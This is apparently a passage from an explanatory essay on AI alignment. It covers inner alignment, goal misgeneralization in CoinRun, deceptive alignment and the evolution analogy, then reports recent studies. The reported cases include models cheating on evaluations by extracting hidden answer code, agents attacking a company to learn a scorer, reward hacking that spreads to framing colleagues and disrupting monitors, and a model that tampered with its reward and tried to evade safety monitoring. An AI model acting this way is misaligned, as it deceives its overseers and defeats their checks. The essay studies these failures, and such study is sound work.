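A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point, that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This fairly describes how they handle most ordinary requests. But a model can serve its users well in conversation and still cheat on programming tasks if training rewarded different behaviour in each.

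### When a correct target is not enough

A designer could write a perfect scoring function and still get a system that pursues something else. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective could differ from the one used in training. They call the problem of making the two objectives match *inner alignment*.

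The multiplexer shows why the score can't always prevent a mismatch. Suppose again that the scoring cases are the 32 inputs that end in 0. Even if the formula counts right answers correctly, all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways to answer the other 32 inputs get the same score, and only one is right on every input. Which one the designer gets depends on other features of the search, such as a preference for fewer rules, and here that preference favours the wrong rule `11####:0`.

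*Goal misgeneralization* is a similar failure in agents. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. The reward was correct, since it depended on getting the coin, but running to the right had earned just as much reward during training. The agents were still skilled at avoiding obstacles, so the failure was not a general loss of ability.

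In both examples, the remedy is to add cases in which the intended and unintended behaviour get different scores, such as levels with the coin in a different place, but the designer has to think of the difference first. For an AI system with broad abilities, many unintended goals may fit the training data, and some may differ from the intended goal only in situations that are hard to simulate.

Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make training more likely to produce the intended goal. A comment on Barnett's post argues that this depends on how simple the intended goal is relative to the alternatives. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If the intended goal takes 20 bits and an equally high-scoring alternative takes 15, the alternative is 32 times as likely. A better understanding of the world might reduce these to 10 and 5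 bits, but the alternative would still be 32 times as likely.

The comment then raises a more serious possibility, *deceptive alignment*. A system with almost any long-term goal could score well in training if it reasons that behaving as its trainers want for now will help it reach that goal later. There are many such goals, so if training can produce systems of this kind, a good score is weak evidence of which goal a system has.

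This argument assumes that training favours goals roughly by their simplicity and that it produces systems with long-term goals at all. Neither is certain. The comment says that training might arrive at the goal of predicting text more easily than at a deceptive goal, but that it could go either way. The CoinRun agents are evidence for goal misgeneralization, but they did not hide anything from their designers.

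### The analogy with human evolution

Human evolution is a much older example of selection producing something that pursues goals other than what it was selected for. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong. They understand the process that made them, but they have no motive to serve its "goal".

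Human abilities grew very quickly compared with the pace of evolution, and some writers extend the analogy to predict a similar jump in AI abilities. They call this jump a *sharp left turn* and expect safety methods to fail when it happens.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human jump in capability had a special cause. By his rough estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, almost everything an individual learned was lost at death. Culture then let each generation pass on some of its knowledge. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design, so Pope sees no similar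 jump available to AI from keeping learning that used to be lost.

He makes a related objection to the example of contraception. Evolution shaped people's brains and reward signals, but each person learned from their own surroundings. Modern people are therefore closer to a new training run of the same design on different data than to a system trained in one environment and used in another. In AI training, developers usually adjust the same network that they later use, which gives them more direct control over what it learns.

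*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in saying that nobody should cite evolution at all in forecasting AI development if the mechanism doesn't apply. It argues that this standard would also rule out most arguments from past cases, because no past case has exactly the same cause as a new one.

Pope's account of the mechanism still weakens the analogy a great deal. It gives a good reason not to forecast the speed of AI progress from the speed of human progress, although he thinks AI could advance rapidly in other ways, such as through AI systems doing AI research. Contraception shows that selection for one thing can produce something that pursues another, but CoinRun shows this too, in a system that developers trained directly, so the claim no longer depends on evidence from evolution.

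### What recent models have done

Recent experiments come closer to the systems the argument is about. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

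| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Specification gaming therefore made it harder to tell how capable the model was, which developers need to know when they decide on safeguards.

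METR also found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. This is more likely because OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning. Such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

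OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked, and tested the models on six unrelated evaluations. Models that had learned to cheat also showed misaligned behaviour on these evaluations.

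Anthropic's training methods and model weights are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and included a request not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In another, the models had trained on about 70,000 invented documents and got no hints in the prompt. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat in that version, and the table shows how often they then misbehaved.

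| Model and run | Average over six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

A single evaluation accounts for most of the effect in some runs. In the first run of Olmo 7B, the other five evaluations average only about 2.4%. To separate the effect of cheating from that of further training, the researchers also trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its comparison model had also become somewhat worse.

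Training on the documents raised the average in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic study had not found. Reading about cheating may therefore explain part of the effect. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the average for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell significantly. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating sometimes leads to wider misalignment, but not consistently.

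A later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found a narrower pattern. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But it stayed aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader. The model seems to have learned to seek reward wherever it could identify a source of it, rather than to be hostile in general. This could still be dangerous, since much of the work people want from AI involves someone or something checking the results.

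### What carries over from evolved rule sets

Evolved rules can exploit a faulty score without intending to, and so can a neural network whose training rewards a cheat. Seeing a system exploit its score is therefore not enough to show that it planned to.

Other features of the recent cases have no equivalent in rule sets. In a fixed set of rules, `11####:0` can affect only inputs that begin with 11. The same weights in a neural network influence many tasks, so training a model to cheat at programming can also change whether it frames a colleague. A designer can remove a faulty rule and see exactly which answers change, but nobody can remove a behavior as cleanly when it depends on billions of weights.

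A rule set can still do serious harm if people rely on it, but they can stop the harm by no longer using it. The argument about switches and resources concerns systems that can predict that people will stop using them and act to prevent it. Evolved rule sets provide no evidence about how likely such behavior is, because a rule for sorting patients can only return one of its fixed answers when given an input.
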